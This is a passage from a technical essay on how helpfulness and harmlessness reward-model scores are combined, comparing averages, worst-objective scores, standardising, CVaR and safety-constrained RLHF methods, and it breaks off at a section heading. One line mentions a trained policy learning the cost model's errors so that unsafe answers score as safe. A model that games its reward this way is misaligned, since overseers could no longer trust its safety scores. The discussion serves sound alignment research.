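where the constant $C(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt but can differ between prompts. Bradley-Terry depends only on differences between scores, so the two models have the same training loss. More data doesn't help. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimated reward converges to the true one, but only up to an additive constant.

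*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studies ensembles, in which several reward models score the same objective and a rule such as the mean, median or minimum combines the scores. The paper says that the median and the minimum are meaningless if the models learn different constants. Helpfulness and harmlessness models are even less likely to learn the same constant, because they are trained on different labels.

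The average doesn't have this problem. Adding $C_H(x)$ to the helpfulness scores and $C_S(x)$ to the harmlessness scores changes the average score of every answer to the prompt by the same amount, $(C_H(x)+C_S(x))/2$, so their ranking doesn't change.

As an example, let answer P score 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and let answer Q score 1.5 and 2.

| Harmlessness scores | P | Q | Higher average | Higher worst objective |
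|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1 | 1.5, 2 | P (2 against 1.75) | Q (1.5 against 1) |
| Plus 2 | 3, 3 | 1.5, 4 | P (3 against 2.75) | P (3 against 1.5) |
| Doubled | 3, 2 | 1.5, 4 | Q (2.75 against 2.5) | P (2 against 1.5) |

P has the higher average because its 1.5-point lead in helpfulness is larger than Q's 1-point lead in harmlessness. Adding a constant to all harmlessness scores doesn't change Q's lead, but doubling them raises it to 2 points and gives Q the higher average. Comparing averages therefore requires only that the two reward models use the same units.

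The worst-objective score ranks P first exactly when P's harmlessness score is higher than Q's helpfulness score. If it is higher, both of P's scores are above Q's helpfulness, so P's lower score is above Q's lower score. If it isn't, both of Q's scores are at least as high as P's harmlessness, so P's lower score can't be above Q's. The ranking therefore depends on comparing a number from one reward model directly with a number from the other, here 1 with 1.5, which requires the two scales to have common units and a common zero. For example, adding more than 0.5 to every harmlessness score would put P first.

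Every conflicting pair behaves this way. Adding a large enough constant to the harmlessness scores makes helpfulness the lower score for both answers, so the more helpful one wins. Subtracting a large enough constant makes the safer one win.

### Is the unit fixed?

In principle, Bradley-Terry fixes the unit, because an answer that scores one point higher always has a 73% chance of being preferred. But this unit measures how reliably annotators choose one answer over another, not how much the choice matters. If nearly all annotators prefer a tidier layout but they disagree about which of two answers is more dangerous, the difference in layout produces a larger score gap than the difference in danger.

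Trained models don't keep to this unit anyway. Vu and colleagues print a pair of answers about the senator's home address whose scores differ by 10.09 points in helpfulness and 45.38 in harmlessness. As Bradley-Terry odds, these differences are about 24,000 to one and $5 \times 10^{19}$ to one. No collection of human choices could support the second figure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a calibration step for any use that needs a reliable probability, such as blocking unsafe answers.

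### A zero on one side only

The two PKU-SafeRLHF oracles from the previous section have different kinds of zero. The helpfulness model learned from comparisons alone. For the cost model $C$, Dai and colleagues added a term for each labeled answer to the comparison loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y)\, C(x,y)\big), \qquad s(y) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if annotators labeled } y \text{ harmful} \\ -1 & \text{if they labeled it harmless.} \end{cases}$$

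Adding a constant to every cost changes this term but not the comparisons, so the labels determine where zero lies. Dai and colleagues interpret the term as a comparison with an imaginary zero-cost answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Annotators labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. On test data, the sign of the cost matched the label 95.62% of the time in the first of three training rounds and about 85% in the other two.

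The helpfulness model has no such boundary. Dai and colleagues included an optional penalty on the squared scores to keep them near zero, but set it to 0 in the first round and 0.01 afterwards. Vu and colleagues used the version 1.0 models, presumably those from the first round, and took the minimum of the raw helpfulness score and the negated cost.

This minimum is only partly meaningful. If it is positive, the negated cost is positive too, so the cost model classes the answer as safe. If it is negative, the answer may be unsafe, or its helpfulness score may be below zero, which is an arbitrary point on the helpfulness scale. For example, the phishing refusal with a warning has a worst-objective score of −5.06 because of its helpfulness score, although its harmlessness is 18.50.

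The reversal with Llama depends on the same arbitrary zero. APO's worst-objective score was 5.30 and Random's was 3.79, and their implied scores on the other objective were 10.44 and 12.75. If helpfulness is the weaker objective for both, adding more than 6.65 points to every helpfulness score would put Random first on the worst-objective score, because its helpfulness would then be higher than APO's harmlessness. If harmlessness is the weaker objective for both, subtracting more than 6.65 points from every helpfulness score would also put Random first. Neither change would affect the helpfulness model's training loss or Random's lead on the average.

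Scores for different prompts are even harder to compare. One policy, when asked about the online black market Silk Road, made up founders for the site and received 15.19 for helpfulness. The safe alternative in the phishing example received only 11.81. Annotators never compared answers to two different prompts, so the training data don't support calling the Silk Road answer more helpful.

The boundary in the cost model can also be in the wrong place. An accurate description of Silk Road scored −9.62 for harmlessness, which classes it as unsafe. A meaningful zero is still better than an arbitrary one, because people can check it against labels and find errors like this.

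### Centring on a reference answer

One fix is to subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt from each answer's score. The unknown constant is in both scores, so it cancels. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, sampled 64 answers per prompt from the reference model and used the estimated median or a higher percentile of their scores as the reference score. When they trained for harmlessness alone, their reference was a canned reply such as "I can't answer that".

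They centre the scores so that they can add their log-sigmoids, a rule between the average and the worst. They tested each step separately on a helpfulness reward, and the results show that where zero is set matters in practice. Centring alone made no difference, as expected, because subtracting a constant from a reward doesn't change the policy that maximises it with a KL penalty. The log-sigmoid alone did worse than the raw reward, partly, they say, because a fixed zero has no consistent meaning across prompts. A minimum also depends on where zero is set, although they did not test one.

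Centring on the median assumes that the reference model's typical answer is equally acceptable on both objectives, which can be badly wrong. Alpaca-7B, Dai and colleagues' starting model, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts. On many of those prompts the median answer would be harmful, yet centring would score it zero, the same as an answer of ordinary helpfulness. Centring would also discard the cost model's own boundary between harmless and harmful answers.

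A canned refusal is a safer reference for harmlessness but a very low standard for helpfulness. In the phishing example, if the refusal with "anything else?" is the reference for both, the safe alternative scores 22.31 for helpfulness and 0.87 for harmlessness, and the refusal with a warning scores 5.44 and 7.06. The refusal with a warning now has the higher worst-objective score, 5.44 to 0.87, whereas on the raw scores it had the lower one, −5.06 to 11.81. The safe alternative's average is 5.34 points higher on both the raw scores and the scores relative to the reference.

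Eisenstein and colleagues instead fix the zero during training, with a small penalty on $(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2$. This pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero without shrinking the difference between them, whereas penalizing the square of each score separately would also shrink the difference. The method assumes that the midpoints are equally good on both objectives. That is doubtful for HH, where the two kinds of comparison come from different conversations, and for any pair in which both answers are harmful.

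Even with this correction, they found the minimum worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation for combining an ensemble's scores. That result applies only loosely here, because models of the same objective disagree by mistake, while helpfulness and harmlessness scores can differ for good reason.

### Standardising

Standardising sets both the zero and the unit. For objective $k$, subtract the mean score $\mu_k$ and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

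$$z_k(x,y) = \frac{r_k(x,y) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Standardising assumes that average answers are equally good on both objectives and that one standard deviation is worth the same on each. It is usually done to stop the objective with the larger numbers from dominating an average. *Two is better than one* (2026) shows how large that problem was for two rewards unrelated to harm, one for agreement among answers and one for the model's own certainty. When the training added the rewards before standardising, the certainty reward outweighed the other in the gradient by roughly ten to one, and accuracy fell. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalises several objectives to avoid an imbalance of scale.

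The result depends on which answers are used to compute the mean and standard deviation. *Two is better than one* uses the group of answers sampled for one prompt, which removes the prompt's constant but makes each score depend on the rest of the group. With only two answers, the standardised scores on each objective are 1 and −1 however far apart the original scores were, so every conflicting pair becomes a tie. The table shows the phishing answers' standardised scores when the group consists of the three refusals, and when it also includes the full instructions with their invented scores.

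| Answer | Average, three refusals | Worst, three refusals | Average, all four | Worst, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe alternative | 0.41 | −0.56 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Refusal with a warning | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.04 | −0.72 |
| Refusal with "anything else?" | −0.91 | −0.97 | −0.41 | −1.25 |
| Full instructions | not included | not included | −0.34 | −1.71 |

Among the three refusals, the warning beats the safe alternative on both measures, although it loses on both with the raw scores. The refusals have similar harmlessness scores, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so a 6-point difference has a large effect. Adding the full instructions raises the standard deviation to 19.3 and puts the safe alternative first again, even though the raw scores of the two leading answers haven't changed.

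*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) computes the means and standard deviations once and freezes them, because running values fluctuate as the policy changes early in training. Using one frozen mean for all prompts keeps the scores stable but doesn't remove each prompt's constant. *ORPG* (2026), which uses a reward model and a cost model of the Safe RLHF type, calibrates the scores with fixed statistics from held-out data, centres each objective within the group of answers to a prompt, and then applies one shared scale to both objectives. Centring removes the prompt's constant, and the shared scale avoids inflating small differences on one objective. But the zero point still depends on the group, so a worst-objective score computed from these values would change with the group.

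### Ranks and win rates

A developer can also discard the scores and keep only the order, such as by recording what share of a set of reference answers each answer beats. Shifting or stretching a reward model's scores then has no effect, but the sizes of the differences are lost. Among the three phishing refusals, the safe alternative ranks first for helpfulness and second for harmlessness, while the warning ranks second for helpfulness and first for harmlessness. The two tie, even though the safe alternative leads by 16.87 points on helpfulness and the warning leads by only 6.19 on harmlessness.

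Lee and colleagues use a compromise, passing the differences between an answer's score and the others in its batch through a sigmoid with an adjustable sharpness. The result approaches a pure rank when the sharpness is high and stays close to proportional to the score when it is low. Neither varying the sharpness from 0.5 to 5 nor rescaling each reward by its minimum and maximum, which requires knowing the range in advance, made much difference to their Pareto fronts. The worst-objective score can still depend on the scale, because which point on a front has the higher minimum can change even when the front doesn't.

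A win probability against one reference answer keeps more information. Under Bradley-Terry it is $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}))$, the chance that an annotator prefers the answer to the reference. If the reference scores zero on both objectives, P's win probabilities are 95.3% and 73.1%, and Q's are 81.8% and 88.1%. Q still has the higher minimum, because applying the same increasing function to both objectives can't change which score is lowest. But Q now also has the higher average, 84.9% against 84.2%, whereas P had the higher average on the original scores. So even when both objectives use the same units, which answer has the higher average can depend on whether those units are points or probabilities.

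Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give a sharper example. One answer beats its reference 90% of the time on each of two objectives. A second answer beats its reference 45% of the time on one objective and 99% on the other. The two answers have exactly the same sum in points, but their average probabilities are 90% and 72%.

### Absolute ratings

Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on ratings of single answers have no free constant, so developers can combine their scores without adjustment. ArmoRM, the oracle for UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, is one such model. The scores are comparable if raters used the scales in the same way, so that a given rating represents the same quality on every objective.

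The worst-objective score can mislead even when the objectives share a numerical scale, as HelpSteer's complexity ratings show. A low rating for correctness is a fault, but a low rating for complexity may be right for a simple request. In one example from Vu and colleagues, a chef has to write an email to the boss recommending a type of salt. OGC-DPO's email scores 46.09 for complexity, while Random's, which contains a placeholder where a citation should be, scores 51.56. Complexity is the lowest score for both, so Random's email has the higher worst-objective score, although OGC-DPO's is better on helpfulness, correctness and coherence and has the higher average (73.2 against 72.5).

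A more modest approach is to give the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models a zero that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Annotators could label answers as helpful enough or not, just as they labeled them safe or unsafe for the cost model. The worst-objective score would then be positive exactly when both models classify the answer as acceptable, even if their units differ. Ranking two acceptable answers by their worst-objective scores would still require common units.

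### The same problem with people's utilities

Economists faced this problem when they asked how to rank policies by their effects on different people. Adding up utilities requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, while identifying the worst-off person requires comparing people's utility levels. Amartya Sen formalized the question with the *social welfare functional*, a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one ranking of the options.

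d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, used this framework to find which rules remain possible when the utilities carry only limited information. They required three things of a rule. The ranking of two options must depend only on people's utilities for those two. An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher. And it must not matter which person has which utility, a condition called *anonymity*.

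| What can change without changing the information | Effect on two reward models | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| A separate constant for each person, with one common unit | Add 2 to harmlessness only | The sum |
| Any increasing function, the same for everyone | Turn both scores into probabilities | Leximin |
| A separate constant and a separate unit for each person | Double harmlessness only | One person decides everything |

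*Leximin* ranks options by the worst-off person and breaks ties by the next worst-off. D'Aspremont and Gevers need two further conditions to derive it: people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence, and the rule is not the mirror image of leximin, which always favors the best-off. The last row is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which applies only without anonymity because a dictator is not interchangeable with anyone else. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way to escape Arrow's result is to use richer information about well-being. For reward models, that would mean collecting safety labels or ratings as well as comparisons.

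The first row applies to two ideal Bradley-Terry models if a developer accepts their units as comparable. If the theorem is taken at face value, the sum, and therefore the average, is then the only rule that meets the three conditions. A minimum would need information that comparisons don't contain. Standardising within a group avoids this result only by breaking the first condition, because adding a third or fourth answer can reverse the order of two others, as the phishing table shows.

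But anonymity is hard to defend when it applies to objectives rather than people. Under anonymity, an answer that scores 13 for helpfulness and −30 for harmlessness is exactly as good as one that scores −30 for helpfulness and 13 for harmlessness. The first might be working instructions for a crime and the second a useless but safe reply, and a developer can reasonably consider the first much worse. Without anonymity, a sum with unequal weights also meets the other conditions, so the theorem no longer singles out the equally weighted average.

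The moral case for leximin doesn't apply here either, because it rests on the claim of the worst-off person, and the objectives compared here aren't people. Helpfulness partly reflects the user's interests, and harmlessness partly reflects those of people an answer might hurt, but neither score measures how well off anyone is.

Objectives also differ from people in that developers decide how many there are. In the salt example, OGC-DPO's email beats Random's on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, three scores that may largely measure the same quality. If they do, the average counts that quality three times. The minimum doesn't change when a developer adds a copy of an existing objective, and this advantage over the average holds for any choice of zero or unit.

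## Is the worst objective found for each answer or for the whole test set?

A test set contains many answers, so a developer has to decide when to take the minimum. The *worst of means* averages each objective over the whole set first and then takes the lower of the two means. The *mean of worsts* takes the lower score of each answer first and then averages those. In symbols,

$$W_{\text{means}} = \min\big(\mathbb{E}[H],\, \mathbb{E}[S]\big), \qquad W_{\text{answers}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(H,S)\big],$$

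where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all prompts and answers. The average score doesn't raise this question, because it comes out the same in either order.

The mean of worsts can never exceed the worst of means. The lower score of an answer is at most its helpfulness score, so the mean of the lower scores is at most the mean helpfulness. By the same argument it is at most the mean harmlessness, and therefore at most the lower of the two. The size of the difference follows from the identity $W = A - G/2$. The worst of means subtracts half the gap between the two means, while the mean of worsts subtracts half the average gap within an answer, so

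$$W_{\text{means}} - W_{\text{answers}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}|H-S| - \big|\mathbb{E}[H-S]\big|\Big).$$

Finding the worst objective for each answer gives the same score as finding it for the whole test set if the same objective is the weaker one in every answer. The two scores differ greatly if some of a policy's answers are helpful but harmful and others are harmless but useless. Suppose that half of one policy's answers score 10 for helpfulness and −10 for harmlessness, and the other half score −10 and 10, while a second policy's answers always score −1 on both.

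| Policy | Average | Worst of means | Mean of worsts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (10, −10), half (−10, 10) | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Always (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first policy scores higher on the worst of means, and the second scores higher on the mean of worsts. In this case the worst of means is no stricter than the average, because averaging each objective over the test set cancels out good and bad scores before the developer takes the minimum.

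### Which order suits a language model?

Both orders have names in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022) survey in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*. Averaging each objective first and then combining the averages gives the *scalarised expected returns* (SER). Combining the objectives first and then averaging the results gives the *expected scalarised returns* (ESR). According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), SER is more common in single-agent work, and ESR is "naturally risk-aware". *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) points out that the two are equal under a linear rule such as the average. Under a nonlinear rule such as the minimum, they can favor different policies.

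*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an early example with two policies and two objectives. Up to a common factor, one policy averages 1.5 on each objective but leaves one of them at zero in every run, while the other policy scores 1 on both. The survey multiplies the objectives, but taking the minimum gives the same result. The first policy is better if returns add up over many runs, and the second is better if each run is judged separately. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the second situation with a patient choosing a treatment, who cares about their own cure and side effects, not the average patient's.

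Someone who asks a chatbot one question is in much the same position as the patient. This favors the mean of worsts, because a harmful answer to one user doesn't become acceptable when another user gets a very safe one. The worst of means suits a developer who wants to know whether a model falls short on helpfulness or on harmlessness overall.

The mean of worsts also requires more from the reward models. Training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant in a model's scores for each prompt, and the worst of means depends only on the average of those constants. Suppose a helpfulness model's scores rise by 10 on half the prompts and fall by 10 on the other half, which doesn't change its training loss. For a policy that always scored (−1, −1), the worst of means is still −1, but the mean of worsts drops to −6 because half the answers now score (9, −1) and half (−11, −1). So a developer who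 prefers the mean of worsts needs reward models whose scores have a meaningful zero on each prompt, which two ordinary Bradley-Terry models don't provide.

When a test samples several answers per prompt, a developer can also average each objective over a prompt's answers, take the lower mean for that prompt, and average these lower means over all prompts. The result lies between the per-answer and whole-test-set scores, or equals one of them. For the first policy in the table, it is 0 if every prompt gets both kinds of answer equally often, and −10 if each prompt gets only one kind.

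### Which form do published scores use?

Papers don't always specify whether they find the worst objective before or after averaging over the test set. Vu and colleagues describe their worst-objective reward as the lowest reward among the objectives, which could mean either. It is probably the worst of means. The OGC-DPO policy for Gemma has an average score of 9.66 and a worst-objective score of 9.13. If 9.13 were a mean of worsts, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores would differ by only 1.06 points in an average answer. In the seven Gemma answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts in the paper's main comparisons, the two scores differ by 8 to 40 points. Those answers are illustrations and may be more lopsided than most, but a typical gap of about 1 point would be surprising.

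Two of those seven come from the OGC-DPO policy itself, and their scores show how the cancelling works. Its refusal to give out the senator's address scored −0.46 for helpfulness and 15.13 for harmlessness, and its description of Silk Road scored 20.75 and −9.62. Over these two answers, the average is 6.45, the worst of means is 2.76 and the mean of worsts is −5.04.

If the published scores are worst of means, the reversal between Random and APO with Llama applies only to that form. The mean of worsts depends on the gap between the two rewards within each answer. The two published scores don't determine that gap, so the mean of worsts could rank the two policies either way. The worst-case win rate for RMOD, a method that steers a frozen model while it writes, instead compares single answers.

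### Rare failures

Neither form reveals a severe but rare failure. Suppose that 99% of a policy's answers score 5 on both objectives, and 1% score 5 for helpfulness and −40 for harmlessness. Mean helpfulness is 5 and mean harmlessness is $0.99 \times 5 - 0.01 \times 40 = 4.55$, so the worst of means is 4.55. The mean of worsts is also 4.55, because no answer scores higher for harmlessness than for helpfulness. A policy that scored 4.5 on both objectives every time would score lower on both forms, although it never produces anything dangerous.

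A developer who cares about the dangerous 1% has to measure it directly. The simplest measure is the share of answers whose harmlessness falls below a threshold, here 1% for a threshold of zero. It needs a threshold that means something, such as the boundary between safe and unsafe in the cost model, and it counts a score of −1 the same as a score of −40. The mean of the worst 1% of answers, which is −40 here, does register severity. The general name for the mean of the worst share $\alpha$ is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a form of it that suits training:

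$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the cut-off below which the worst share $\alpha$ of scores lies, and the other term subtracts the shortfall below it, averaged over that share. For the worst 10% of answers in the example, the cut-off is 5 and 1% of all answers fall 45 points short, so the result is $5 - 0.45/0.1 = 0.5$. With $\alpha$ at 100%, the result is the ordinary mean of 4.55. The result depends heavily on $\alpha$, so someone who picks 10% when failures occur 1% of the time will see a mediocre score instead of an alarming one.

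Small test sets can also miss rare failures. If 1% of answers are failures, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none. It takes about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, and the mean of the worst 1% would then be based on only three answers.

The order of the steps also matters for a tail measure. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) treats SER and ESR as special cases of a wider choice between applying a risk measure to each objective and then combining the results, or combining the objectives first. For safety, there is a good reason to apply the tail measure to harmlessness alone. The tail of the per-answer minimums mixes dangerous answers with useless ones, such as the phishing refusal, whose lower score of −10.50 was for helpfulness.

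### When very safe answers offset unsafe ones

Averaging causes similar trouble when developers set a safety limit on the average. Safe RLHF, for example, maximises helpfulness while keeping the mean cost below a set level. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this fault *safety compensation*. In the paper's example, a policy gives two answers, with costs of −10 and 5. The mean cost is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe.

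Their method, RePO, replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$. A safe answer then counts as zero however safe it is, so it can't offset an unsafe one. The mean in the example becomes 2.5, and it can reach zero only if no answer is unsafe. RePO splits each training batch by the sign of the answers' costs. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The penalty weight $\lambda$ grows, up to a ceiling, as long as unsafe answers keep appearing, and it never decreases.

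Peng and colleagues started with a model whose mean cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on the mean cost did not make the model safer, but training with RePO steadily reduced the number of unsafe answers. They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a DPO-based method that also limits the mean cost. The table shows helpfulness as the change from the starting model.

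| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Mean cost | Safe answers | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
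| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safety compensation is easiest to see with Llama, where Safe RLHF's mean cost of −6.92 is comfortably below zero, yet 23% of its answers are unsafe. The Llama results don't isolate the effect of changing the rule, because RePO also ended up with a much lower mean cost. The Alpaca results are better evidence of that effect, because the mean costs are fairly close (−12.50 and −13.85) while the share of unsafe answers falls from 9.4% to 3.9%. However, Peng and colleagues used a published Safe RLHF model for Alpaca instead of training their own, so other differences in training may have contributed. GPT-4, which judged answers to a partly different set of prompts, found far fewer of them safe but also put RePO first. Its judgment is a useful check because the other three columns come from the two models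 that also guided RePO's training. The reward model supplied the helpfulness figures, and the cost model supplied the mean cost and the share of safe answers. If a policy had merely learned the cost model's errors, the cost model would still rate its answers as safe, but GPT-4 would not.

The rectified cost is still a mean, so it doesn't single out the worst failures. If 1% of answers have a cost of 40 and the rest are safe, the mean is 0.4, the same as if 40% of answers had a cost of 1.

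Some researchers prefer to keep the limit on the mean. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses a rectified penalty, but applies it after averaging, as $\max(\mathbb{E}[C], 0)$ instead of $\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)]$. For costs of −10 and 5, the first expression is 0 and the second is 2.5. The paper argues that a limit on every answer would make training brittle, because the largest violation would drive it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adds that such a limit is hard to meet with a neural network, since the cost of every possible answer would have to stay below zero. These are good objections to a strict limit, but they are weaker against RePO, which averages the violations and caps the penalty. For the same reason, RePO offers no guarantee, and 4 to 9% of its answers remained unsafe.

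### Limits on the tail

More recent methods put the limit on the distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the costs of the trained policy and of the reference model from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. If the policy's cost is no higher at any rank, its costs are lower in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance*. The paper's method, RAD, takes a weighted sum of the policy's improvements over the reference model at each rank and requires it to reach a set amount. Equal weights cover the whole distribution, and CVaR weights cover only the highest-cost answers.

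The rule adds up the ranks where the policy improves and ignores those where it gets worse. With equal weights, a policy could therefore meet the requirement by making safe answers safer while its worst answers got worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds in full only if no rank gets worse, and report that these declines typically shrink towards zero during training.

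They trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails with three random seeds. The CVaR version gave safe answers 97% of the time, against 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. Its mean cost was higher than Safe RLHF's but its tail cost was lower, so a developer who looked only at the mean would have chosen the model with more unsafe answers. However, the CVaR version won fewer helpfulness comparisons. Among other weightings, equal weights gave 92% safe answers, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a version aimed at a single rank gave 88%, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

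The cost model that produced these figures also guided the training. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between seeds. A version with exponentially rising weights did better, winning 28.0% of comparisons and losing 19.9%.

Liu and colleagues train directly on the worst answers, applying an existing method, RA-RLHF, to different shares of them. They then score each policy on the worst 20% and the worst 80% of its answers. Their main experiments use Pythia-70M, a very small model, and a harmlessness score equal to the negated cost.

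| Share of worst answers used in training | Mean of worst 20% | Mean of worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |

Training on the worst 10% improves the tail by almost 3 points. It also gives the best result on the worst 80%, where the policy trained on 90% should have had the advantage. Training on the tail may have worked better for this model, in which case the table doesn't show what a developer has to give up for a safer tail. The table doesn't measure helpfulness either. Liu and colleagues propose a single policy that takes the share as an input, so a developer can adjust the share after training. This policy scored 8.54 and 9.19, about the same as policies trained for one share each.

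Their training objective scores each prompt by its worst share of answers and then averages over prompts. This gives extra weight to terrible answers that a prompt gets only occasionally, but not to a rare prompt that always gets them. If 1% of prompts always get −40 and the others always get 5, the objective is 4.55 whatever share is used. To account for rare prompts, a developer must pool the answers to all prompts before selecting the worst, as Chittepu and colleagues do.

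### Rare preferences

Averaging can also hide a group of users whom a model serves badly. Lee and colleagues' MAESTRO trains one policy to follow whatever weights a user gives to the objectives. The standard way to train such a policy is to draw weights from a fixed distribution and maximise the expected weighted score, so weights that are hard to serve but rarely drawn have little influence on training.

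If one policy scores $\Delta$ lower than another in a hard region of weights that has probability $\varepsilon$, and $\Delta$ higher everywhere else, its expected score is higher by $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$, as calculated earlier. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the difference is $0.98\Delta$. Training on the expected score therefore favors the policy that neglects the hard region, and favors it more strongly the rarer that region is.

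Drawing the hard weights more often would help, but developers don't know in advance which ones are hard. Lee and colleagues found that drawing mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but made the Pareto front collapse for humor and helpfulness. Drawing mostly extreme weights restored it. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training. It starts by drawing all weights equally often, then shifts after each batch towards the weights with the lowest scores.

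This protects rare preferences but doesn't guard against rare bad answers, because the method averages each objective over prompts and answers before finding the worst weights. If a policy gives the same answers whatever the weights, the worst weights put everything on the objective with the lower mean, so the result is the worst of means. The policy with 1% dangerous answers would still score 4.55.

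## What happens when a model is trained or decoded to maximise the worst objective?

Developers can use the worst-objective score to compare finished models, or they can train a model to maximise it. This is called *max-min training* because the policy maximises a minimum. Developers can also apply the idea at decoding, by changing how the model picks the next words without changing its parameters. With the usual KL penalty, the policy that maximises the worst-objective score also maximises a certain weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, so max-min training is a way of choosing the weights.

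### The game and its solution

Imagine an opponent who picks a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for helpfulness, which leaves $1-w$ for harmlessness. The opponent tries to make the weighted score low, while the developer picks the policy that makes it high:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{0 \le w \le 1}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[wH + (1-w)S\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For a fixed policy, the opponent minimises the expression by putting all the weight on the lower mean score. The inner minimum is therefore the worst of means, and the whole expression is the worst of means minus the KL penalty.

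Here the policy is chosen first, and the opponent then chooses $w$. The problem is easier to solve in the opposite order, and Sion's minimax theorem (1958) shows that swapping the order doesn't change the optimal value. The theorem applies because the expression is linear in $w$ and concave in the policy. It is concave in the policy because expected scores are linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL penalty subtracted from them is convex.

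Once the opponent has fixed $w$, the developer faces the ordinary training problem with the reward $r_w = wH + (1-w)S$. Its solution, $\pi_w$, has the known form that DPO relies on, with $r_w$ as the reward and the normalising constant

$$Z_w(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_w(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

Substituting this policy into the game leaves a problem in $w$ alone, which is to minimise

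$$D(w) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_w(x)\big].$$

This function is convex, so a simple search finds its lowest point. Its slope is the difference between the two mean scores under the policy $\pi_w$:

$$D'(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[H] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[S].$$

If the slope is zero somewhere between $w=0$ and $w=1$, the opponent stops there, and the two mean scores are equal. If the slope is positive even at $w=0$, a policy trained for harmlessness alone still scores higher on helpfulness than on harmlessness, and all the weight falls on harmlessness. If the slope is negative even at $w=1$, all the weight falls on helpfulness. A developer can tell which case applies by training one policy for each objective and checking which of each policy's two scores is lower.

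With more than two objectives, some can share the weight while others get none. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* that all objectives with positive weight end up with the same expected score, and that those with zero weight score higher.

A developer who knew the right weights could therefore train on a fixed weighted sum instead of solving the max-min game. But the right weights depend on the prompts, the reference model, the size of the penalty and the scales of the two reward models.

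A developer can estimate the weights before any training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) do this in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* for a related problem, in which the weight enforces a required gain in safety but the function to minimise has the same form. They sample answers from the reference model once, score them, find the weight from those scores and then train a single time. With 128 answers per prompt, the weight settled after about 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the estimate was too high, especially when the required gain was large. The number of answers probably matters because the estimate depends heavily on the few sampled answers with the highest weighted scores.

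### Refuse, comply or help in part

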